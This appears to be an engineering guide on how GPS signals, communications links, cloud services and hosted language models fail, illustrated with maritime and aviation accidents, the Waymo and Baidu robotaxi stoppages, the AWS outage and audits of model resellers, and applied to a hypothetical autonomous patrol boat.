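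Satellite positioning signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground, so they are easy to disrupt. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) distinguishes jamming from spoofing. Jamming is interference that prevents a receiver from locking on to the satellites, so the receiver reports no position or a degraded one. Spoofing uses counterfeit signals to make the receiver report a false position or time that looks normal. In the Safety-Critical Systems Club's terms, jamming removes the data's availability, while spoofing removes its integrity, the property of being correct and unaltered. A simple alarm can detect jamming, but detecting spoofing requires comparing the receiver's output with another source.

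### Two ships with faulty receivers

Ordinary equipment faults can have the same effects as interference. The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's *MARCO POLO* (2025) describes a ferry that ran aground off southern Sweden in October 2023. Just before 02:00, a date fault set one of the ship's two GPS receivers back to March 2004. The electronic chart and the radars rejected its signal, and alarms sounded repeatedly for ten minutes. The crew acknowledged the alarms but took no further action.

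Meanwhile, the chart had switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. It allowed for a drift to starboard when the ship was drifting to port. On the screen, the ferry followed its planned route east of the island of Hanö, but the real ship passed to the west and struck two shoals. An hour after the second grounding, the master told rescuers that the ship was in water 30 metres deep. The other receiver had worked throughout, and the ship was broadcasting its correct position to everyone else.

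The investigators blamed inadequate procedures for navigating after losing GPS and the crew's reliance on a single method. A Swedish monitoring network had recorded no GPS disruption in the area. The loss of signal was obvious at first, but the chart then showed an estimated position that was wrong, and the crew trusted it for three hours.

The ATSB's *Near grounding of Rosco Poplar, off Bond Reef, Hydrographers Passage, Queensland* (2024), the official Australian investigation, describes how a bulk carrier nearly ran aground after a GPS fault. The ship was crossing the Great Barrier Reef at night in May 2022 when one of its three GPS units began to give a false position, probably because of a faulty antenna. That unit supplied both electronic charts, both radars and the transmitter that broadcast the ship's position. No alarm sounded, because the unit still reported acceptable accuracy.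 The ship passed less than 200 metres from a reef that ships normally clear by about 1,500 metres. The pilot changed course only after noticing that a navigation light showed red, which meant unsafe water. When the true position returned, the ship's position on the chart jumped about 1,700 metres.

The crew's other ways of checking the position relied on the same receiver. The pilot had brought a portable navigation unit but had not set it up to work independently of the ship's sensors. The second mate checked the ship's position against a light but took the range and bearing from the electronic chart, so the result could only agree with the chart. A traffic operator ashore received a grounding alert and took it for a computer error. Anyone who lists a cross-check in a failure case should trace the source of its data.

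### How often interference happens

EASA lists 49 flight information regions (blocks of airspace) as affected by GNSS interference in the 30 days to 25 November 2026. It infers jamming mainly from the position quality that aircraft broadcast, so the list is better evidence of where interference is likely than of any single case. Sweden and five neighbouring countries counted nearly 123,000 disrupted flights between January and April 2025, according to GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming* (2025). In April, interference affected more than 27% of flights in the region.

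Counts based on pilots' reports are much lower. RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026) cites EASA's figure of about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach to landing. It also quotes an estimate that the true number is 50 times higher. A presentation from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO, 2026) gives a pilot reporting ratio of 2.6% to 8.1%. EASA's guidance now allows airlines not to report jamming that has no effect on safety, so reports could fall even if jamming does not.

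The tracking company Windward counted more than 180 affected vessels in the Red Sea area in the first quarter of 2025, according to the maritime news site gCaptain. The false positions jumped by an average of 6,300 kilometres. Software can easily reject a jump of that size, but an error of 200 metres is harder to catch and is enough to put a boat on the rocks in a harbour.

It can be hard to tell whether interference caused an accident. Analysts attributed the grounding of the container ship MSC Antonia in May 2025 to spoofing, but the owner had not confirmed this, according to Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*. A month later, two tankers collided in an area with active interference, but the owner of one of them and an official maritime information centre both blamed navigational error (RNT Foundation, 2025).

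Most civil users affected by satellite navigation interference are not its intended targets. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide from the air navigation industry, links the disruption particularly to flights over or near conflict zones. A harbour far from any conflict probably faces less risk, but governments also interfere with GPS in their own countries for training and tests.

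### The New Mexico air ambulance crash

On 14 May 2026 an air ambulance hit a mountain in New Mexico, killing all four people on board. The US military was jamming GPS in the area at the time. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) does not yet give a cause. The crew's briefing included a notice that GPS might be unavailable over a wide area. Even at 50 feet above the ground, that area had a radius of 210 nautical miles, so a similar exercise near a coast could affect boats.

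About eight minutes after take-off, the pilot reported losing GPS. Three other aircraft in the area reported the same problem. A controller gave the crew headings to fly, and a supervisor asked the military to stop jamming. Soon afterwards the crew said they could see their destination, and the controller cleared them to approach it by sight on a moonless night. The supervisor then told the military that jamming could resume. The plane struck the mountain five minutes later.

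The destination airport had also lost its automated weather broadcast, and the briefing contained a notice about this too. Pilots need a local pressure reading to set their altimeters, and without one the rules prohibited both of the airport's instrument approaches. *GPS jamming active when King Air struck mountain*, from the US pilots' association AOPA, describes the crash as apparently the first fatal accident in which GPS interference was a factor. The US Department of the Interior's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026) states only that jamming may have contributed to the crew's loss of navigation. The crew had chosen to fly by sight by the time of the crash, so jamming's role is still uncertain. But the two outages overlapped, and the patrol boat's engineers should consider what would happen if the boat lost its position and its weather feed on the same night.

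### Other equipment that uses the signal

Interference can also affect equipment that uses the satellite signal for purposes other than navigation. EASA lists shifting clocks and false terrain warnings among the symptoms of spoofing. It asks airlines to report cases where a false warning led a crew to climb steeply without coordinating with controllers. On ships, the Royal Institute of Navigation's *The Impacts of GNSS Interference on Maritime Safety* found unnecessary connections between satellite receivers and other equipment, including radar and radios that could perform their main function without those connections.

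Interference can affect an aircraft's position data even after the aircraft leaves the affected area. ICAO's presentation includes an analysis of 397 transatlantic flights that encountered spoofing over the Black Sea. About 74% broadcast acceptable position quality again after leaving the area, but about 10% were still broadcasting the worst possible quality value when they reached oceanic airspace.

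If the patrol boat's receiver developed the Marco Polo's fault and the software accepted the date, the boat's computers would set their clocks to 2004 and reject all their security certificates as not yet valid. They could then refuse the remote operator's connection, so a positioning fault could also cut off communications. If the link stayed up, the operator could no longer rely on the video's time stamps.

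### Failure case: a false position

Suppose the patrol boat's receiver reports a position, say, 200 metres west of the true one, with its usual accuracy figure. The steering software corrects for the apparent error, which moves the boat 200 metres east of its route. The remote operator's chart shows the boat on course because it uses the position the boat reports. The boat could run aground or enter a basin closed for diving. The vision model may detect a quay wall, but it cannot detect a submerged shoal or a closure that exists only on the chart. If the boat also broadcasts its position, other crews will look for it in the wrong place.

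Loss of signal needs a separate failure case. In this case, software detects the gap and starts a fallback, and the engineers calculate how long the boat stays safe after that.

To catch a false position, the engineers need checks that do not use the receiver. Software could compare the measured depth with the charted depth, or a fixed beacon's direction in the camera image with its direction on the chart. It can also reject a sudden jump that implies an impossible speed, a test that EASA uses to look for spoofed aircraft, but a slow drift would pass that test. A second receiver would help against a faulty antenna like the Rosco Poplar's if the software compares the two, but the same counterfeit signals could mislead both.

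When a check fails, the boat should slow down and alert the operator, who can steer by video after confirming that the picture is live. The boat should not use dynamic positioning to hold its place, because a false position could cause it to drive across the harbour. A receiver may keep reporting a wrong position after the interference ends, so the operator should check the boat's position against a fixed mark before turning automatic steering back on.

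## How communications links and cloud services fail

Communications links and cloud services may also do part of the patrol boat's work, while a data feed or positioning signal only gives it information. A link failure cuts the boat off from the person who can overrule it, and a cloud region failure cuts it off from the program that plans its routes. Engineers should therefore begin each failure case by stating what the link or service does.

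### Four jobs that need separate failure cases

| Job | On the patrol boat (invented example) | If the service stops | A failure that is harder to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying commands | The operator's steering and stop commands | Nobody ashore can steer or stop the boat | A command arrives late |
| Bringing human help | A person checks a new route limit against the radio message | The boat waits for an answer | The link works, but nobody is free to answer |
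| Running a model or planner | The route planner in one cloud region | The boat gets no new routes | Routes arrive so slowly that the traffic has moved on |
| Holding configuration | Login details and software settings | Often nothing, until the next restart | A wrong setting reaches every boat at once |

Delay matters most for commands. At 10 knots the boat covers about 5 metres a second, so if a stop command takes four seconds to arrive, the boat travels another 20 metres first. A link that drops and recovers may also deliver an old command. If an operator sends "proceed" just before the link fails and a ferry then leaves its berth, the boat should not act on the command when it arrives. Engineers can give such commands an expiry time so that the boat ignores them if they arrive late.

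Human help needs both a working link and a person with time to respond, so testing the link proves only half of it.

### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, Fortune reported. The outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later, according to Smart Cities Dive. It knocked out traffic lights across the city, where Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs hundreds of cars.

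Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A car sometimes also asks a remote worker to confirm that it may go. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a Waymo blog post from three days after the blackout, attributes the delays to a backlog of these requests. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals during the blackout, but so many asked for confirmation at once that some stood waiting for answers in streets that were already jammed. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

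Waymo did not pause its service until 6 p.m., nearly five hours after the power failed. At 4 p.m. its press team said that the cars were still serving the city, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). At 5:46 p.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire.

### What the city's hearing established

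City supervisors publicly questioned Waymo on 2 March 2026. A summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and the city's first responders moved at least two of the cars.

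City staff also struggled to reach the company. *Waymos Are a Huge Drain on Public Resources, Government Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the emergency management department made 31 calls to Waymo, and that one employee spent 53 minutes on its hotline for first responders, mostly on hold. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. If the same staff handle both, the hotline will be slowest when emergency services need it.

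The number of stalled cars is uncertain. SFCTA puts it at more than 1,500, but *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) puts Waymo's whole San Francisco fleet at 800 to 1,000 cars. Wilkins reports nearly 1,600 separate stoppages, which would fit a fleet of that size if many cars stopped more than once. Waymo has not resolved the discrepancy, and in January its lawyer called the number of stalled cars a trade secret, according to SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026). At the March hearing, the company also declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

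Reports differ on whether the cars lost their connection. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* states that the mobile network failed and cut the cars off. Waymo describes a queue of requests, which could form only if the requests were getting through. Both accounts could be true on different streets. The difference matters for a failure case because extra staff would shorten a queue but wouldn't help a car without a signal.

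### How a queue of requests grows

About 70 Waymo remote workers are on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). That is roughly one worker for every 43 cars. This works as long as cars need help rarely and at different times. A blackout is a common-cause failure that makes many cars need help at once.

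The wait can grow quickly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company has ten operators who each take 30 seconds to clear a request, so together they clear 20 a minute. On an ordinary day, 6 requests arrive each minute and no queue builds up. Then the traffic lights fail, and 30 arrive each minute. The queue now grows by 10 a minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting. A car that sends a new request at that point will wait 15 minutes while the operators clear the requests ahead of it.

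Small changes in the assumptions have large effects. If congestion makes each request harder to judge and the average time rises to 45 seconds, the ten operators clear only about 13 requests a minute. After half an hour, 500 cars are waiting and a new request takes more than 37 minutes. Under the original assumptions, adding five operators after half an hour would raise the rate from 20 requests a minute to 30, which would stop the queue growing but would not reduce the 300 cars already waiting. Even if the lights came back at that moment and requests fell to 6 a minute, the original ten operators would need about 21 minutes to clear the queue.

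The order in which operators take requests also matters. In a simple queue, a car blocking a fire station can wait behind one stopped harmlessly at a kerb. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suspects that poor sorting and assignment of requests makes delays worse than a shortage of staff alone would. He adds in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so operators might have to free one car before another could move. That is hard to arrange in a system that treats every car as independent.

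### Who or what failed, and what Waymo changed

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving car safety, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. He thought the company lacked the capacity to help so many cars at once and should have suspended the service as soon as they began having trouble.

His diagnosis fits the evidence well, although the software contributed to the load. Each car followed a rule that Waymo wrote for a small fleet and kept as the fleet grew. A reviewer of the safety case could have asked how many requests a citywide blackout would produce. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, made much the same point in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), noting that California often loses power. She has also called for rules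 requiring companies to have back-up remote operations, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

Waymo's main change was to reduce the number of requests by sending its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also told the city that it had trained hotline staff further and introduced a way to prioritise urgent problems. Reducing demand is probably the more robust remedy, since no affordable number of staff could cover every emergency. But it creates risks that a reviewer should examine. The confirmations were a safety check, and a car that requests fewer of them relies more on its own software at unlit junctions. The information about power cuts is also a new external dependency, and a blackout that disables mobile masts could stop it reaching the cars.

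Crowds and bad weather have since disrupted Waymo's service. On 4 July 2026, dozens of its cars became stuck in traffic after a fireworks display and some ran out of battery power, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor then asked California for statewide standards on how driverless cars should operate during major events and emergencies. Before a storm on 18 November 2026, Waymo reduced its fleet, which limited how many cars could need help at once. Some still stalled on flooded streets, including one that blocked a junction, and the company paused the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*.

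### The Wuhan stoppage of March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Apollo Go, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Early the next day, police said that nobody was hurt and that the likely cause was "system failure", but they were still investigating. A traffic officer said in a video that at least 100 cars were affected, according to The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Other accounts range from about 80 to 200.

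Some passengers could open the doors but did not dare step into fast traffic. In HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*, one man recounts sitting for nearly two hours on an elevated road with lorries passing on both sides. He could not get through on the emergency button. The car eventually drove itself to the hard shoulder, and he left after police arrived.

The police statement does not explain which system failed, and the unofficial explanations conflict. Customer service staff told passengers that the network was at fault. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, states without naming a source that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and that this triggered a programmed stop. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, citing the business newspaper Nikkei Asia, reports that a preliminary inquiry found Baidu engineers had ordered moving cars to stop so that they could collect data.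 Carscoops (2026) attributes the same claim to one unnamed source.

The city's transport bureau promised on 2 April to publish its findings. In early September, Baidu had still not disclosed the cause, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

An owner can learn from Wuhan without knowing which explanation is correct, because each describes a failure that could happen elsewhere. If the cars lost their cloud connection, the remedy is to give each vehicle a safe way to leave the road without help. If engineers sent a harmful command, the link worked as intended and a better one would not have helped. The remedy in that case is to restrict who can send a command to the whole fleet, test each command on a few parked vehicles first, and program each vehicle to reject commands to stop in a live lane except in an emergency.

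Regulators acted before any cause was public. China stopped issuing new licences for driverless vehicles in April and told local governments to review their own safety arrangements, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Baidu's service in Wuhan stayed shut while officials investigated, though other companies' existing services continued. The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reports that the national review ended in late June and licensing gradually resumed. By August, people in some outer districts of Wuhan could hail Baidu's cars again.

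A draft compulsory national standard, completed in June, is more directly useful to engineers. According to 凤凰网, if communications become unstable or remote assistance fails, the driving system must control the vehicle appropriately using what it has on board and may not leave the problem to a remote helper.

### When a satellite network stops a fleet

The Starlink outage of August 2025 also stopped a whole fleet, leaving two dozen uncrewed US Navy boats adrift. Starlink has close to 10,000 satellites, so losing one matters little, but that redundancy did not help when the whole network failed. Marine Link reports that Navy officials recognised the network as a single point of failure. Intermittent connection problems had already disrupted another series of tests in the preceding weeks, and their cause was not immediately clear.

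Bryan Clark, an autonomous warfare specialist at the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, argues that the Navy should accept such risks because Starlink is cheap and available almost everywhere. That is a reasonable argument about continuity of service, but it is persuasive on safety only if every boat can lose the link at any moment without endangering anyone. The owner needs separate evidence that they can.

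### Failure case: loss of both links to the patrol boat

If a power cut ashore disables the site that both of the patrol boat's links pass through while the boat is crossing the fairway, the remote operator can no longer see or steer it. From on board, this failure looks the same as an operator sending no commands. The control-room software should therefore send a short message every second or so to confirm the connection, and the boat should start its fallback when several in a row fail to arrive.

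A partial loss is harder to handle. Commands may still reach the boat after the video has frozen, so the operator could steer by an old picture. The time stamps on the video should reveal this, but the boat also needs to check both directions of the link.

The boat should first leave the fairway using its vision model and stored chart. It can then hold position in water the owner has chosen beforehand. This works only while satellite positioning is available, so the engineers need another failure case for losing both the link and satellite positioning. When the link returns, the boat should discard any commands queued during the outage and wait for a new one from an operator who has seen live video.

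### Why a stop can be safe for one vehicle and unsafe for a hundred

Stopping is a sensible fallback when a single self-driving car cannot determine how to proceed, because traffic can usually get past it and a technician may arrive within the hour. Engineers who test one vehicle at a time may not notice how much they rely on those conditions. When a hundred cars stop together, they can block the detours around one another and the roads recovery crews need. In Fortune, Koopman asked readers to imagine thousands of stalled robotaxis after an earthquake.

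The terms used in automated driving can hide this problem. A "minimal risk condition" is the state a driving system should reach when it cannot continue. Smith wants the industry's standard definitions to set a minimum for what counts as one. He says a car that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably does not qualify as "level 4", the classification for vehicles that need no human to take over.

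For each fallback, the failure case should state how many vehicles could enter it at once and where they would be. Vehicles need an on-board way to get clear of traffic so that safety does not depend on outside help. The owner should also set a limit at which the service shrinks or stops. In the hypothetical queue, 30 cars are waiting after three minutes and a new request takes 90 seconds. An operations manager who stops accepting new trips at that point has a far easier job than one who acts after half an hour.

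Suspending a service also needs planning, because the vehicles have to go somewhere. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Returning to the dock may work well as a fallback for one patrol boat but cause a collision if a whole fleet heads for the same narrow harbour entrance. The owner could give each boat its own waiting area and return time, and store these on board so that the boats can follow the plan without the failed link.

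### The AWS outage of October 2025

Cloud failures can spread in a similar way, as one program after another waits for a service that has stopped. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, divides each of its regions into availability zones, which are separate groups of data centres. On 19 and 20 October 2025, its Northern Virginia region had failures lasting about 14 and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how they began.

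DynamoDB is a database service that many customers and other AWS services use. Programs look up the addresses of its computers in a directory, the domain name system (DNS). Those addresses change constantly, so AWS updates the directory automatically. A program called the Planner writes lists of current addresses, which AWS calls plans. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. The copies run independently in three availability zones, so that one can fail without stopping the updates. The trouble came from an unlucky sequence:

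1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use. It then met unusual delays while it worked through the list of names.
2. The Planner kept writing newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The second Enactor started a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional name and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its earlier check no longer held, and it did not check again.
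5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and so removed every address for that name.

From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, programs that looked up DynamoDB in the region received no address. The deletion also left the automation unable to recover on its own, so engineers had to correct the directory by hand. They found the cause by 12:38 a.m. and restored the entries by 2:25 a.m.

Most of the disruption came after that repair. AWS rents out virtual servers, and the program that manages the physical machines behind them depends on DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was down, customers' running servers kept working, but the program lost control of many of the machines and could not start new servers on them. When DynamoDB returned, the program tried to regain control of so many machines that attempts expired before they finished, and each retry added to the work. The backlog resembled Waymo's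 queue, except that expired attempts had to start again. AWS had no established procedure for this, and its engineers limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the program, which had recovered by 5:28 a.m.

Another backlog then delayed the network settings that new servers needed. Automatic health checks marked servers as faulty when their settings had not arrived, and took working equipment out of service. Engineers turned off part of this automation at 9:36 a.m. to restore the capacity. The server service returned to normal at 1:50 p.m.

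The patrol boat's engineers should allow for a service staying disrupted after its supplier fixes the original fault. In this case the fault lasted less than three hours, and the after-effects lasted almost twelve more. A fallback designed to last only as long as the repair could run out long before the service is usable.

### Why back-ups inside one region did not help

Availability zones protect customers against damage to a data centre, such as fire or flooding, because copies of their software in another zone should keep running. The zones offer much less protection against a fault in something they all share. The three Enactors ran in separate zones, but they took plans from the same Planner and edited the same directory entries. Similarly, a customer could run its software in three zones and have every copy look up the same missing address.

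Customers who used DynamoDB to keep copies of their data in other regions could reach those copies throughout the outage, although changes passed slowly to and from Northern Virginia. But some services in other regions also depended on Northern Virginia. Customers of Redshift, an AWS data analysis service, could not use one common type of login in any region for about an hour and a half, because Redshift looked up users in Northern Virginia.

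AWS's support website switched to another region as planned, but a supporting system then began returning invalid responses about customers' accounts, which locked out legitimate users. AWS had designed the website to bypass that system if it failed to respond, but had not allowed for invalid responses. A test that only switched the system off would not have revealed this silent degradation in the fallback.

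The choice of region may matter too. AWS published six reports on major disruptions that began between January 2020 and October 2025, and five concern Northern Virginia. That region is also the company's most popular, according to InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System*, so a fault there can affect more customers and services and is more likely to count as major. The number of reports therefore doesn't prove that the region is less reliable for a given customer, but an owner with a free choice of region should at least ask what else depends on it.

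### Failure case: loss of the route planner's cloud region

Suppose the cloud region that runs the patrol boat's route planner fails during a patrol. The boat stores its current route on board, and the vision model still detects obstacles, so nothing dangerous happens at first. The risk grows as the route gets older. If the port closes a basin for diving, the boat will continue towards it because no new route arrives. The owner also has to assume that the language model that reads port radio messages runs in the same region, so it may have failed too.

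The boat should slow down and alert the remote operator when its route is older than a limit set by the owner. The operator can then listen to the port radio and steer by video. The engineers should check that this fallback does not also depend on the failed region. If the control room's login service runs there, an operator who is already logged in may be able to continue, but the person taking over at the end of the shift may not be able to log in.

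A second planner in another region would keep the boat patrolling if that planner has its own login service and its own copy of the charts and route limits. The copy could be slightly out of date when the first region fails. For example, if the port closed the basin a minute earlier, the closure may be recorded only in the failed region. The operator should therefore confirm current closures with the port before the boat follows a route from the second planner.

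## How third-party models fail in service

The language model that reads port radio messages for the patrol boat can fail even when every link and data centre is working. The boat's requests pass through several layers of software and equipment, and a change in any of them can alter the answers while the product's name stays the same. Few of these changes produce an error message, so in most failure cases for a third-party model, the answers get worse without warning.

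### The layers of a hosted model

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates how likely each possible token is to come next, and the serving software picks one. The model itself is a large file of numbers, called weights, and the other layers surround that file.

| Layer | What it does | A change that could affect the patrol boat (invented example) |
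|---|---|---|
| Reseller, if there is one | Passes requests to a provider and bills the customer | Some requests go to a cheaper model |
| Filters and system instructions | Block some requests and tell the model how to behave | A new instruction to be brief makes the model leave out the time a closure ends |
| Model version | Produces the answer | A newer version writes "Basin 2" where the old one wrote "south basin" |
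| Serving software | Shares requests among machines and picks each token | A bug sometimes discards the most likely token |
| Hardware | Does the arithmetic | A different chip rounds numbers differently and tips a close choice |

Requesting a dated version of a model does not guarantee that its behaviour will stay the same. The provider should keep the same weights, but it can still change the system around them. Some hosts also quantise models, storing the weights with fewer digits to cut running costs, which can change the answers.

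### Outages

*An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) covers the outages and incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI posted on their status pages up to August 2024. The records span eight services, including ChatGPT and Claude. A typical incident took about an hour to resolve, but the mean was nearly three hours because a few lasted more than a day. For OpenAI's and Anthropic's developer APIs, the median gap between incidents was about two days. Only 6.15% of the incident reports included an explanation of the cause.

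Published availability figures can make a service look better than it is for an individual customer. OpenAI's developer interface averaged 99.82%, or about 16 hours of outage a year. But that figure counts a minute of partial outage as only 0.3 of a minute, even though a customer caught in one may have no service at all. Counting partial outages in full raises the total for the period from 3,340 minutes to 7,891. OpenAI's *Errors on API Endpoints* (2025) also warns that the company averages availability over all customers, models and types of error.

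More recent counts suggest that disruption has grown. The network-testing company Ookla counted days when one of four major AI apps drew more than ten times its usual number of user complaints. It found six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. An app that gains users quickly will also gain complaints, so part of the rise may reflect popularity.

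### Slow and refused answers under load

Overload is a common cause of failures inside a provider. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, classified 156 serious incidents on Microsoft's model-serving platform from April to June 2025. About 60% began in the inference engine, the program that runs the model. Of those, 40% were time-outs and 29% came from running out of memory or another resource. In May, a quarter of the incidents took more than about 49 hours to bring under control.

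Some long requests timed out at the platform's front end even though the model later finished the answer. When traffic surged, the engineers capped the queue and limited how much each client could send, which protects the service as a whole by refusing some requests. Speech models also occasionally returned malformed output under load.

A late answer may be useless to the patrol boat. If the model takes two minutes to process a closure, the boat may already be in the basin. An accident in the port would also produce a burst of radio messages, so the boat is most likely to reach its own request limit when it most needs answers.

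### Anthropic's serving faults of 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025 without causing an outage. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and sells it both directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms.

On 5 August, a routing bug began sending some ordinary requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers that Anthropic was preparing for much longer inputs. These servers gave worse answers. At first the bug affected 0.8% of requests. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August made the problem much worse, and in the peak hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

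A faulty setting introduced on 25 August sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that did not fit the context. A few people who asked questions in English received replies containing Thai or Chinese characters.

The remaining bug was in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip. Anthropic's software used a shortcut to find the most likely next tokens, and under certain conditions the shortcut returned completely wrong ones. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the problem. Engineers removed it in late August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. After that, the same request could work once and fail the next time.

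The effect on customers depended on how they bought the model. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, and neither cloud had the other two bugs. Testing Claude through one seller would therefore have given little information about how it behaved through another.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. Its own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. On 12 September, 38 days after the routing bug began, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's status-page entry for the incident, reported that the company had identified the causes. An owner who relied on the supplier's notices would have used the degraded service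 for most of that time without knowing why its quality had dropped.

### Updates that change behaviour

A provider can also change behaviour on purpose and get an unwanted result. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces a later decline in quality to three changes in the software around the model. The changes affected Claude Code (the company's programming tool) and two related products.

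On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the tool's default reasoning effort from high to medium to make it faster. On 26 March it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful (Willison, 2026). On 16 April the company added an instruction that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls, according to LeadDev. The instruction caused a 3% drop on an evaluation, the technical blog ice-ice-bear (2026) reports, and Anthropic removed it four days later. Once again, Anthropic could not at first reproduce the problems in its own tests.

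The three changes did not affect the interface for developers, so they would not have affected the patrol boat's software if it called Claude directly. But the next change might affect an owner who had bought a finished product. Instructions can also change without the company's approval. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the version of the chatbot Grok on the social network X ran with altered system instructions on three occasions in 2025. Grok's maker, xAI, blamed two of these changes on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

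### One open model on several hosts

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so several companies may host the same one. Each host chooses its own serving software, chips and settings.

Chauvin and colleagues measured how often hosted models change. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints at 10 companies. An endpoint is an address where a customer's software sends requests for a particular model. They asked for a single token and the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Those probabilities vary a little between identical requests, so they compared one day's average with the next day's and counted only shifts far outside the endpoint's normal variation.

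Seven of the companies had a total of 37 suspected changes. The rate ranged from zero at OpenAI to about two a year for each endpoint at the host Fireworks. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the changes, but they probably also made up most of the sample. After one change, a date-stamped version of the open model DeepSeek-R1 had a different most likely first token.

No company confirmed a change. Two said they could not share details, and one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. A shift in probabilities does not show that answers became worse, and at least one of the 37 shifts was probably superficial. The study is good evidence that hosted models change without notice, but weak evidence of how often those changes do harm.

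### Whether a reseller delivers the advertised model

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the makers do not sell them. They found 17 such services, used in 187 research papers, and tested eight models on each of three popular ones. To identify the model behind each of these 24 endpoints, they used fingerprinting, in which they sent a set of revealing questions and matched the answers to a library of known models.

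Fingerprinting matched eleven of the 24 endpoints to a different model from the one advertised. Two services sold OpenAI's GPT-5 but gave answers that looked like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. In a trial on endpoints whose models the researchers knew, fingerprinting wrongly flagged 3% of the endpoints that served the advertised model and missed 5% of substitutions. At that false-positive rate, errors would explain about one of the eleven mismatches.

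The largest fall in accuracy, however, was at three resellers whose endpoints passed the fingerprint check. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google and about 37% through each reseller. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause. Each reseller's answers matched Google's at nearly the same rate, so the resellers may have shared a supplier or a setting. Buyers who confirm a model's identity therefore still need to test it on their own task.

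The same open model also performed differently depending on its host. On a legal test, DeepSeek-Chat scored about 10 percentage points lower through one reseller than through the official service, and fairly close to the official score through the other two.

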